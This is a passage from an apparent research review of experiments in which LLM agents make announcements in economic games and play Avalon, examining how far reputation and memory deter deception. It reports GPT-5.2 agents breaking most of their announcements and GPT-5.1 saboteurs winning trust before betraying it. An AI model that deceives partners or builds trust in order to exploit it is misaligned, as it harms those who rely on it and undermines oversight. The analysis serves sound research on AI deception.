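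A large gap also does not prove that anyone manipulated Llama. The Claude agents gained the most from Llama's presence, but only 14% of their announcements were false. Llama's average trust in them rose from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five, presumably because they mostly did what they had announced. Deception is a more plausible explanation for the GPT-5.2 agents, whose announcements were false 79% of the time.

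The mix of models strongly affected both earnings and honesty. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents, reversing the earlier gap. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, but when it announced first among four Claude agents, only 21% of its announcements were false. An agent's record with one set of partners may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat another.

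Agents responded more clearly to past conduct in a board game about hidden loyalties. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon with agents on GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are secret saboteurs. The players discuss whom to trust and vote on teams for a series of missions, and a saboteur on a team can make its mission fail. The saboteurs win if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, the loyal side wins unless the saboteurs identify Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the saboteurs are.

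The same five agents played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each time. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote down observations about one another, which they could read in later games. They cited past behavior 105 times in their discussions. For example, an agent named Eve preferred to start with a pair that "historically plays a bit more conservatively". Their descriptions of a player also varied with the role it had just played. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games when it was loyal, and never after games when it was a saboteur.

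These impressions seem to have affected whom the agents chose. Ellawela counted favorable descriptions of each agent over the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two agents with the most favorable descriptions joined 46% more approved missions than the two with the fewest. The difference was 38% after excluding cases in which leaders picked themselves.

Because roles were assigned at random, an agent's loyalty in one game did not predict its loyalty in the next. At most, its record could help others recognize how it behaved in each role. Some agents saw the danger of relying on past games. One of them, Bob, warned that it could be "a trap if either of you rolled evil this time".

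### Building trust before sabotage

A saboteur in Avalon can let early missions succeed to win trust, then make later ones fail, much like the deceptive adviser in Sobel's theory. Saboteurs did this in 9 of 12 games (75%) with GPT-5.1 set to medium or high reasoning effort, and in 27 of 76 games (36%) at low effort.

The evidence is limited, as the experiment designed to compare levels of reasoning effort included only six games at each level. Saboteurs built trust first in no games at low effort, five at medium and four at high, so the tactic did not become steadily more common with more reasoning. Still, the result points to a problem for the deterrence argument, because the loss of future trust can deter only an agent that plans ahead, and such an agent can also build trust in order to exploit it.

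Avalon does not test whether reputation deters manipulation, because the game assigns the saboteurs their role and their prompts tell them to deceive. They can choose when to betray the others, but have no reason to become loyal. Being caught also does them little harm in later games, where everyone gets a new role.

The game Avalon can show whether memory helps loyal players resist deception. Ellawela ran 60 games with memory of earlier games and 60 without, using groups of five to ten players. Saboteurs won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that memory helped the loyal players.

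### Short games, leading prompts and older models

The games in *CoopEval* lasted five rounds on average, and those in *When Agents Lie* lasted ten. An agent could stay honest that long and still betray its clients after a thousand deals. The rules and payoffs were also the same in every round, so an agent could not wait for an unusually large deal before cheating. Avalon is closer to real betrayal in this respect, because a saboteur can save its sabotage for the mission that decides the game.

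The prompts may also have encouraged dishonesty. Shi and colleagues told agents to maximize their outcomes, and asked them separately what they planned to do and what they would say. After the announcements, the researchers asked for each agent's "ACTUAL action" and stressed that this choice was private. A model could easily take this as a hint that its words and actions should differ. An agent arranging a real sale would not normally get such a hint.

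Models may also recognize the games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is partly because it appears so often in training data. An agent trained on many discussions of tit-for-tat may cooperate in that game without being able to work out how much a bad reputation would hurt it in an unfamiliar business.

A private plan that describes a lie before the agent tells it is better evidence of intent than a broken announcement alone, but it too has limits. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is itself text the model generates and may not reflect what causes the model's choice. The plan also goes into the prompt for the final decision, so the model may follow it partly to stay consistent.

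Newer models have since surpassed all the ones in these experiments, and the researchers repeated few of their findings across models. Ren and colleagues repeated only the prisoner's dilemma, with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both cooperated 95% of the time when the reputation system was in place, compared with 10% and 25% without it. Tewolde and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2. In single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, while the newer models almost always defected. Results from older models may therefore overstate how well agents behave when nobody keeps a record.

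The other findings come from fewer models. Shi and colleagues tested one version of each of three models, and Bhandary and colleagues tested the effect of remembering lies only on GPT-5 mini. Ellawela found the link between reasoning effort and trust-building only in GPT-5.1. That experiment is especially worth repeating on newer models, because better planning could make an agent both easier to deter and better at choosing when to betray.
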